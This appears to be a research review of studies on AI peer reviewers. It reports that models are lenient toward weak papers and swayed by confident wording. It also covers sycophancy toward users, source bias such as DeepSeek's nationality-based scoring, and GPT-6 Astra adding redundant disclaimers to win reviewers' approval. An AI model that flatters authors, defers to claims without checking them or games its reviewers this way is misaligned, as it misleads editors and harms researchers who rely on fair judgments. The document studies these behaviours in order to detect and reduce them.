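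The excess is largest for weak papers. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored ICLR papers about 2.48 points higher than people did when the human average was 3.5, and about 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5. Some of this is regression to the mean. If 60% of the variation in human averages reflected lasting differences between papers, and the overall average was 5.7, a second group of human reviewers would give these two sets of papers averages of about 4.4 and 6.8. GPT-5-mini averaged about 6.0 and 7.2, so it would still be more lenient towards the weak papers, scoring them 1.6 points above the second group, compared with 0.4 points for the strong papers.

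Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by using one human review per paper to sort the papers by quality and comparing only the remaining reviews. The weakest papers still scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews, with almost no gap for better papers.

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini rated 479 of 500 rejected papers as acceptable, but they counted any score of 5 or more as acceptable. On ICLR's scale, a 5 means slightly below the acceptance threshold, and the next score down is 3. Many of the 479 papers may therefore have received a 5, which recommends rejection.

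### Leniency and susceptibility to framing

A reviewer can be lenient without being influenced by framing, for example if it adds two points to every version of a paper. Suppose a score is *m* + *g* + *f*, where *m* is the paper's merit, *g* is the reviewer's general generosity and *f* is the effect of presentation. If a model scores papers higher than people do, the difference could come from *g*, *f* or both. Comparing the model's scores for two versions of the same paper cancels *m* and *g*, leaving only the difference in *f*. A harsh reviewer can also favour confident wording, as GPT-5.5 did in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, where its scores averaged about 3.5.

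Extra leniency towards weak papers is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. Confident claims that the evidence doesn't support may raise some papers' scores, but the reviewer may also miss errors or avoid giving low scores. To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite rejected papers with plainer claims and measure how much of the extra leniency disappears.

Leniency can also hide a model's susceptibility to framing when researchers look only at decisions. The four models that accepted more than 98% of 137 manuscripts each rejected at most two. More flattering versions could therefore have gained at most two acceptances per model, however strongly the models responded to framing. The same thing happened with Gemma and Qwen in the confidence experiment.

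The effect would show up in a ranking, though. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average scores were between about 6 and 7 for papers of every quality. If favourable framing added half a point, that would be about half the range.

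## Detectors, warnings and stricter instructions

To protect model reviewers from spin and confident wording, journals and conferences could screen papers for exaggerated claims, warn the reviewers about spin, give them stricter instructions, or hide the authors' account of their results until the reviewers have judged the evidence. Models can already find some kinds of spin fairly well, but there is much less evidence that finding it leads to better verdicts.

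### Comparing a conclusion with its abstract

Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used a model's mistakes to detect spin. The model classifies whether a cancer trial met its primary endpoint (another name for the primary outcome), first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from the full abstract. If the answer changes from yes to no, the conclusion may be misleading.

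The 250 trials came from seven leading journals. Each compared two groups and had a single primary endpoint. Two researchers checked the trials and found that 146 met their endpoint and 104 did not. Three OpenAI models classified every trial, and the table shows how often they were right.

| Text shown to the model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 87% | 87% | 92% |
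| Methods and conclusion | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusion | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

The best model, o1, wrongly called ten failed trials successful when it saw only the conclusion, but corrected itself when it saw the full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary endpoints without saying which was which. The other two correctly named the better treatment, but o1 apparently didn't realise that this was the control.

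For comparison, Windisch examined ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusion. Seven conclusions stated the failure plainly or reported only the failed endpoint, two mentioned the failure alongside other results, and one reported only a favourable subgroup. If one in ten of the roughly 90 failed trials that o1 recognised from the conclusion had a similarly misleading conclusion, the method missed about as many misleading conclusions as it caught, but this is only a guess because the sample is so small.

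The method can detect only conclusions that mislead the model. It misses a common form of spin, in which the conclusion reports that the primary endpoint failed and then dwells on a secondary success. This may explain why it flagged only about 10% of the failed trials, far fewer than the human audits described earlier would suggest. A more capable model might also infer that a conclusion with no mention of the primary endpoint comes from a failed trial. The method would then miss that conclusion too, because the model had interpreted it correctly.

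Asking a model directly whether an abstract contains spin is simpler and covers more kinds of spin. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had screened 663 abstracts from three psychiatric journals this way and flagged 45% of them. The true share may differ because the model makes errors. Average accuracy in the experiment by Yun and colleagues was 67%. If GPT-4 Turbo were that accurate on both spun and neutral abstracts, a flag rate of 45% would mean that about 34% of the 663 abstracts contained spin.

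### Checking claims against the evidence

Some spin is invisible in the abstract because the authors have replaced the outcome they planned to measure. Ajdovec and colleagues had three small open models vote on whether a planned outcome matched a reported one. For example, a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion" does not match a reported outcome of pain alone. The vote was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for 79%.

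The models also mislabeled about 21% of matching pairs as different. At a journal where most authors report what they planned, this error rate would produce many false alarms. Older language models trained specifically for the task did better, although on a somewhat easier version of the data. The newer models can explain their answers, but about one in ten explanations contained invented material.

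James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a more general tool for finding overclaiming. It takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction and searches the rest of the paper for relevant text, tables and figures. It then scores how far the claim's wording goes beyond that evidence, from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (a major exaggeration).

The researchers collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored each claim, first from the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews. The researchers trained a smaller model on the individual scores, then tested it on other papers by comparing its scores with the average score for each claim. Training raised the model's correlation with those averages from 0.43 to 0.65, and its average error was 0.15. Two people with PhD-level expertise rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the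 automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also reworded one claim from a paper about how training changes "embeddings", the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences. They did not change the evidence.

| Version of the claim, paraphrased | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| The embeddings' movement towards the origin is one of several changes that organise them | 0.10 |
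| The embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.20 |
| The movement is consistent and clarifies poorly represented regions | 0.60 |
| A formal proof shows that the embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order makes sense because the paper contained experiments but no such proof. But a model that scored only the strength of the wording could produce the same order. A harder test would keep the words "formally prove" and add a valid proof, which should lower the score to nearly zero. The tool was also trained on scores from language models, so it may have learned any tendency they have to judge a claim by its tone.

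A model also did badly at judging claims against evidence in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used a list of each paper's methods and results to label claims from computer science papers as supported, overstated, contradicted or something else. Two PhD students labelled 40 of the claims using the same material. Both agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels, but neither agreed with any of its 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels.

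GPT models had retracted nearly all of those 40 claims while rewriting the papers, so the sample may have been unusually hard. Still, an editor would act mainly on the claims that a detector flags, and decent agreement across all claims can hide poor accuracy on the flagged ones. James and colleagues warn that a high overstatement score should prompt a person to look more closely at a paper and should not be a reason to reject it.

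### Does a warning protect the judgment?

The main evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who tried to shrink the gap between the benefit scores that 22 models gave to spun and neutral abstracts of the same trials. In one prompt, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier answer. In another, they asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then score the treatment in the same reply. Both prompts included a definition of spin and a statement that spun abstracts deserved more scepticism.

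| Prompt | Average gap, 30 cancer pairs | Average gap, 150 pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect spin, then score | 1.14 | Somewhat below 1.99 |

The correct label is mostly of theoretical interest, because someone has to know the answer before giving it to the model. A journal could use either of the other two warnings.

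The models' own labels probably helped so little because they were often wrong. Average accuracy on the cancer abstracts was 0.67, so the models labeled spun abstracts as "spin" about 34 percentage points more often than neutral ones (2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.34). Correct labels reduced the gap by 1.44 points. If the models' labels had the same effect when right and the opposite effect when wrong, they would reduce the gap by about 0.34 × 1.44 = 0.49 points. The actual reduction was 0.79. On the larger set, where accuracy was 0.60, the same calculation gives a reduction of 0.19, but the gap did not shrink.

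Surprisingly, having models detect spin first worked better on the cancer abstracts than telling them the correct answer. The models' detection was imperfect, so better labels can't explain the advantage. A warning may affect a model's scores more when the model has just written "yes" itself. Detecting spin first may also have led the models to score both versions of an abstract low, which would bring the scores closer together. On the larger set, correct labels worked best.

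The colposcopy trial described earlier shows how warnings changed individual scores. These are the benefit scores from GPT-4o Mini.

| Prompt | With spin | Without spin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct label | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Model's own label | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Detect spin, then score | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The correct label lowered both scores by a point, even though it marked the neutral abstract as free of spin. Just mentioning spin may have made the model more negative. If the model had labelled the spun abstract correctly, the prompt with its own label would have been identical to the prompt with the correct label. The different scores of 6 and 7 therefore suggest that it had wrongly labelled the spun abstract as free of spin.

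An experiment could test how warning labels affect scores by making some of the labels false. If calling a neutral abstract "spun" lowers its score as much as a correct warning lowers a spun abstract's score, the model is responding to the label rather than the text. A prompt that asks for scepticism but gives no label would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction alone.

### A smaller gap can mean a worse judgment

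A model could eliminate the gap between its scores for spun and neutral abstracts by giving every treatment a 2. The invented scores below are for a drug that failed its trial, described in one spun and one neutral abstract, and a drug that worked, described in an enthusiastic abstract. Someone who had read both full trial reports would score the failed drug 3 and the successful one 8.

| Reviewer | Failed drug, spun | Failed drug, neutral | Successful drug | Gap for failed drug | Average error |
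|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Suspicious | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

The suspicious reviewer has the smallest gap but the largest error. The cancer abstracts can't reveal this problem because every trial had a null primary outcome, so a model isn't penalized for doubting everything. The test needs abstracts about treatments that worked, including some with enthusiastic wording. Excessive suspicion is a realistic risk, since the physicians in the DOCTOR trial who were best at spotting overstated conclusions also marked down more of the sound ones.

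The right gap for the cancer abstracts may not be zero, because the two versions don't always report the same results. If it is 2 points, the correct-label prompt produced almost exactly that gap and the detect-first prompt overcorrected. The gaps alone don't show which prompt produced more accurate scores.

### Rewarding caution instead of confidence

General instructions to be strict have worked less well than the detect-first prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a strict prompt lowered scores but did not consistently make reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Unlike the strict prompt, the detect-first prompt named a particular fault and made the model answer a question about it, but the two experiments also used different models, texts and tasks.

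Naming a fault is also risky, because authors can write so that they seem to avoid it. Liao and colleagues asked models to rewrite paragraphs from computer science papers, either only to polish them or to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When addressing these concerns, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added many disclaimers. In one case, the paper's scores showed that one set of summaries simplified the text more, but the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

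Two other models reviewed single paragraphs, with instructions to check whether the claims matched the evidence. On ten-point scales, they scored GPT-6 Astra's reviewer-oriented versions 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness than its polished ones. Some of the increase was fair, because many of the claims the model withdrew had been too strong. But when the researchers removed only the added qualifications from rewrites by four models, overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points. Two PhD students had checked 60 such qualifications against the full papers, and both judged 36 redundant.

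Removing text can also remove useful content, and scores fell further when the cuts were longer. Scores still fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases with the shortest cuts. A fair control would remove the same number of words from elsewhere in the paragraph.

This appears to contradict the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found, but the two results involve different kinds of caution. "The method appears to work" weakens a claim without giving a reason. "This comparison does not establish why the method works" identifies a specific limit, which a reviewer looking for overclaiming may treat as a sign of rigour even if it tells the reader nothing new. The reviewers also saw only one paragraph, so they could not check whether the rest of the paper already dealt with the point.

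Instructions to look for overclaiming could therefore lead reviewers to reward disclaimers instead of confidence, and authors can add disclaimers just as easily. Liao and colleagues did not vary the reviewing instructions, so their experiment doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. It does suggest that a test of a stricter prompt should include papers with unnecessary caveats as well as papers that overclaim. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's reviewer-oriented versions harder to read than its polished ones.

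### Hiding the authors' verdict

One way to keep a reviewer from reacting to a paper's wording is to show it an evidence sheet instead of the paper. The sheet lists what the study did and found, and leaves out the authors' opinion of it. Liao and colleagues built such sheets by having a model extract each paper's task, methods, setup and results. They told the model to copy every number exactly, to include cases where a rival method won or tied, and to leave out explanations, claims of novelty and words such as "strong" and "promising".

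One sheet lists a new method's test score as 87.35 and two rivals' scores as 86.70 and 87.50, and shows that the new method scored lower than the second rival. A reviewer who reads the sheet doesn't have to find this unfavourable comparison in the paper's prose. For the invented knee trial, the sheet would list the 3-point reduction in pain with its interval and p-value, then all six secondary outcomes, with no claim that the drug is promising.

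A sheet can't restore a result the authors left out. A sheet made from the knee trial's spun abstract alone will list the improvement in sleep but give no figures for pain. The model that extracts the evidence also reads the authors' prose and may copy their emphasis. It may also make mistakes, as GPT-4o-mini often did when it extracted arguments for Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. Sheets may also omit things a reviewer needs, such as the reason a comparison is fair.

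Liao and colleagues made the sheets mainly for models to write from. They did not test whether the authors' wording affects reviewers less when they read a sheet instead of the paper. Their only attempt to use the sheets for judging was the claim checker whose "overstated" labels the students rejected. Using evidence sheets to protect reviewers is therefore only a proposal. A simple first test would be to make sheets from the confident and hedged versions of the same paper. If the sheets differ in more than trivial ways, some of the authors' wording has carried over into them.

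Another proposal is to let the model read the whole paper, but in stages:

1. It reads the question and methods, and rates the design.
2. It reads the results, states whether the primary outcome improved, and rates the evidence.
3. It reads the authors' conclusion, and judges whether the results support it.

The software would save each rating before showing the next part, so the model couldn't revise its view of the methods after learning that the drug had failed. This could also reduce bias against null results. If the model then scores the evidence again after reading the conclusion, any consistent rise in its scores would measure how much the authors' verdict had swayed it, because a conclusion contains no new data.

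Existing experiments offer only indirect support for staged judging. When the text included the results, o1 correctly identified whether a cancer trial had met its primary endpoint 97% of the time, so current models should be able to do most of the second stage. But all four of Windisch's conditions included the conclusion, so they don't show what happens when a model judges the results first. The detect-first prompt from Yun and colleagues also divides the task into steps, but the model reads the whole abstract before it answers. Staging also would not remove spin in the results section, such as the selective figures in the colposcopy abstract.

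### Testing a reviewer before using it

Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing model reviewers on paired rewrites to see whether changes in wording affect their assessments. A conference could do this with its own prompt and rating scale, then choose the model and settings that give the most stable results. This could keep the conference from using an especially susceptible reviewer, though it doesn't protect an individual review.

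The test can detect bias, as it did when the researchers told reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. The researchers did not test whether a conference that selects its reviewers this way makes better decisions.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much a model's scores vary between repeated reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so about 95 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of 0.2 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24, so the same test would take about 600 pairs. Both numbers would be higher if wording affected some papers much more than others.

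A conference should check a model's written comments as well as its scores, because decision-makers may ignore the scores and still rely on the comments. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' data, the comments changed most in how favourably they described a paper's presentation, which is easy to defend. But comments on the confident versions were also more positive about the methods, theory and contribution, which were supposed to be the same in both versions.

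Researchers could use the same pairs to test whether evidence sheets and staged judging protect reviewers from the influence of wording. Reviewers would assess confident and hedged versions, plus copies with planted errors, with and without each protection. A useful protection would shrink the gap between a reviewer's assessments of the two versions without making it worse at finding the errors.

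## Is this sycophancy towards the text?

Knowing why reviewers respond to a paper's wording would help in choosing between these protections. An obvious possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please someone at the expense of accuracy, but researchers nearly always measure sycophancy towards the user. The user who asks for a review is usually an editor or another researcher, not the paper's author, so the term fits only if models also defer to whoever wrote the text.

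### How researchers measure sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject. In 44 of them, sycophancy included contradicting a correct answer to match a user's mistake. Other papers covered adopting the user's opinions, overpraising their work or holding back unwelcome feedback. Every category concerns the user's beliefs, abilities or feelings, and none concerns a third party. Different tests can also give opposite results. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that checks whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one about personal advice.

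*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,600 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave up a correct answer about 20% of the time. When the suggestion was right and the model had been wrong, they adopted it about 53% of the time. Following a suggestion is therefore often useful, and is sycophantic only when the model gives the user's view more weight than it deserves.

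In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's self-image. On requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of human replies. The humans may have been too blunt, but another test avoids that problem. The researchers described moral conflicts from each side in turn, and in 48% of them the models told both people they were not in the wrong, which no consistent moral view would allow.

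### Four explanations and how to separate them

A reviewer's preference for confident papers could have at least four causes. The first is deference to the author. A model might give the verdict the author would like, or it might simply believe what the author writes. Only giving the desired verdict is close to sycophancy in the usual sense.

The second explanation is that models have learned to treat confident style as a sign of quality, perhaps because good papers in their training data tended to sound confident. The third is weak checking, where the model doesn't compare the claims with the numbers and so relies on the paper's account. The fourth is that the model draws a reasonable inference from hedges, which may reveal an author's private doubts.

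Four tests could help to separate them. Each would use confident and hedged versions of the same paper.

| Test | Deference to the author | Style as a sign of quality | Weak checking | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the user wrote the paper, or that a stranger did | Higher scores for the user's paper, if the model favours users | No change | No change | Little change |
| Add a critic who disagrees, and vary who sounds surer | Sides with the authors | Sides with whoever sounds surer | May side with either, whatever the numbers show | Gives more weight to whoever knows the data |
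| Put the correct numbers beside each claim | Wording still matters | Wording still matters | Wording matters much less | Wording matters less |
| Say that a program added the hedges at random | Wording matters less | Wording still matters | Little change | Wording stops mattering |

Suppose a reviewer gives the confident version of a paper 6.4 and the hedged version 5.6 when the prompt includes "I wrote this", but 5.9 and 5.5 when the prompt attributes the paper to a stranger. The paper scores 0.3 points higher on average when it is the user's, which looks like flattery. The gap between the two versions also doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, so half of the larger gap depends on the user being the author. Sycophancy towards the user can't explain the 0.4 that remains for a stranger's paper.

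If the critic test used the knee trial, the authors might write that the drug "clearly reduces pain" while an independent critic writes that it "may not". The researchers would then swap the wording so that the authors hedge and the critic sounds confident. A reviewer that has learned to trust confidence should switch sides, while one that defers to authors should stay with them. A careful reviewer would side with neither and point to the wide confidence interval.

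Unlike the other explanations, weak checking doesn't explain why reviewers prefer confidence to caution. A model that never looks at the numbers could still ignore tone. Weak checking gives the wording more influence, but something else has to make that influence favor confidence. The explanations can therefore all be true at once, and the tests would show how much each contributes.

### Is it about the user?

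*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment so far. Shapira et al. gave multiple-choice questions to two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied its stated source: the user, another person, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

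The user's claims moved the models somewhat more than claims from another person without credentials, so the user has some special influence. But claims from experts and reference works moved them far more. In another condition, the user and a source such as a professor backed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy.

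The researchers also told the models either that the user would read the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. A separate task confirmed that the models could use information about who would see the answer when their score depended on it. These results count against approval-seeking as the main cause, although the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count and asked for a single letter, which leaves much less room for flattery than a written review does.

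These results suggest that a model can believe a paper too readily even when it doesn't see the author as its user. A paper's author is more like an expert source than an ordinary user, and expert sources had more influence. However, Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback on a user's work. Reviewing has something in common with both, so results from factual questions may not fully apply to it.

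How people state a claim also matters. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, and more sycophantic after "I believe" than after "the user believes". Seo and colleagues likewise found that confidence was among the framings that mattered most, while a user's claim to be an expert made little difference. This is a problem for the reasonable-inference explanation, because real expertise is usually a better reason to believe someone than a confident tone. But a model can't verify either one, and the same models did respond when the prompt attributed an answer to a third-party expert.

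*Syco-bench* comes closer to the test that varies whether the user is the author. One of its four parts measures how much a model favours an idea attributed to the user over one attributed to someone else. Scores on this part differ substantially between models and correlate only weakly with scores on the other parts, such as the one measuring whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend. This part uses ideas rather than confident and hedged papers, so it can't show whether wording matters more when the user is the author.

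*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) used bets in which siding with the user meant that another person lost. All four models showed some sycophancy when siding with the user harmed nobody else, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcompensated when it harmed someone. Accepting a weak paper can also harm others, such as researchers with competing submissions, but a review prompt rarely mentions them.

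### Changing only the named source

When only the named source changes, neither writing style nor the difficulty of checking the text can explain a change in a model's judgement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The prompts attributed the statement to a person, a person of a given nationality or a language model, or named no source.

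When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". The fall was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The reason in its output was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

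That is an inference from the source, but a poor one, because who makes an argument doesn't change whether it is sound. The results also don't look like general deference to authors, which should have raised agreement whoever the author was. Three of the four models agreed less on average when told that they had written the statements themselves. However, these were short political statements, and the models are now old.

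Tests of whether language-model reviewers favour prestigious authors have had mixed results. Alharbi found almost no effect on scores. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average of 7.43 when the authors were anonymous, 7.44 when they came from famous universities and 7.38 when they came from obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages differed just as little. But Howell and colleagues found a preference for prestigious institutions, and in the 2024 experiments by Ye, Pang and colleagues, papers attributed to well-known researchers received more favourable reviews. A preference for famous authors can't explain the effect of confident wording in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, because they removed the authors' names.

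### When authors' statements count against them

We wouldn't expect a reviewer that flatters authors to punish them for being candid. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. In October and November 2026, they took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires authors to state how they used AI, and replaced only that statement. The new versions said that the authors had used no AI, had used it for writing, code or research help, or had let an AI agent plan and run the experiments under their review. An extreme version said that AI had done all the work.

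Five language models and one decision model, Jev, rated the papers. Jev returns probabilities for each rating instead of text. The language models gave either a rating alone or a written review followed by a rating. The table shows the average change in rating from the "no AI" version on a ten-point scale.

| Reviewer | AI agent, rating alone | AI agent, after a review | AI did everything, rating alone | AI did everything, after a review |
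|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer marked down papers that said AI had done everything. The drop for the agent statement was statistically significant only for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer that rated those versions.

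Even small drops in ratings can change which papers are accepted. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI review. Where the agent statement had lowered ratings significantly, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than it would have been with a second review alone.

This is good evidence against simple flattery, but it is compatible with the reviewer believing the author. A reviewer that takes a paper's confident claims at face value may do the same with a damaging admission. The penalty for hedges also fits this explanation, because authors who hedge are expressing doubt about their own work.

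Reasonable inference could also explain part of the drop. A reviewer can't see whether an AI agent ran the experiments properly, so some extra doubt is defensible. Leysen and colleagues object that the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data, when doubt should have led them to look more closely. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash supports this objection, because its penalty for the extreme statement shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51 when it wrote a review first. The paper and the disclosure were the same both times, so a sound inference shouldn't have depended so heavily on whether the model wrote a review before giving its rating.

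The wording of the statements limits what these results can show. The extreme version was the only statement of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the penalty. Each type of AI use also had only one main wording.

Models don't seem to score text lower just because AI wrote it. In Li, Gu and colleagues' simulated conference, model-written papers with no disclosure scored higher than human ones, though invented results in the model-written ones may have helped. Even so, the two experiments suggest that AI-written text can raise a score, while an explicit statement of AI authorship lowers it. A tendency to please authors wouldn't explain either effect.

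### What the evidence favours

No experiment has yet run all four tests on language-model reviewers, but the existing results favour some explanations over others.

| Result | Explanation it favours | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers penalise hedges that a model added | Style as a sign of quality, or reasonable inference | Nobody told the reviewers that the hedges were artificial |
| Models can recognise spin and still respond to it | Weak checking, or style as a sign of quality | The prompt that asked for a benefit score didn't mention spin |
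| Reviewers find more errors when told to cross-check | Weak checking | The instruction may also make them more suspicious |
| Reviews repeat the limitations that authors state | Believing the author, or weak checking | The limitations may be the paper's real weaknesses |
| Naming a different source changes agreement | Inference from the source, though often a poor one | The texts were political statements |
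| Disclosing AI-run research can lower scores | Believing the author, or reasonable inference | The statements differed in more than one way |

Weak checking probably contributes a good deal, but it doesn't fully explain the penalty for hedges. A learned preference for certain styles seems the most likely additional cause, since the penalty looks too large to come from reasonable inference alone. This ranking is tentative, and a test in which reviewers are told that a program added the hedges could change it.

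The best case for calling the behaviour sycophancy is that deference to users may be part of a broader tendency to believe claims too readily. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less to users but also became less responsive to credible sources, including when those sources were right. The researchers searched separately for weights that supported updating on reliable sources, and about a third of the weights they selected were the same. If the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights, calling only one of them "sycophancy" may seem arbitrary.

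If "sycophancy" covers every case of believing a claim too readily, it no longer identifies anything about pleasing people. Some of the reviewers that prefer confident papers, such as GPT-5.5, are also harsh. "Over-reliance on the authors' account" is clumsier but more accurate. People often ask models for feedback on their own drafts, and "sycophancy" is the right word for any extra generosity a model shows when the user is the author.

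The distinction affects which remedies to try. Passing a test for flattery of users doesn't show that a model can review other people's work well, and reducing deference can make a model stubborn. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet's rose to 98%. A reviewer like Opus might resist an overclaim but also ignore a sound rebuttal from the authors.

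AISI found that turning a user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A reviewing system could try the same with a paper's claims, turning "the drug clearly reduces pain" into "did the drug reduce pain?" and having the model answer from the results. AISI tested this only on users' own claims, in areas without clear factual answers, so it would need a separate test with research papers.
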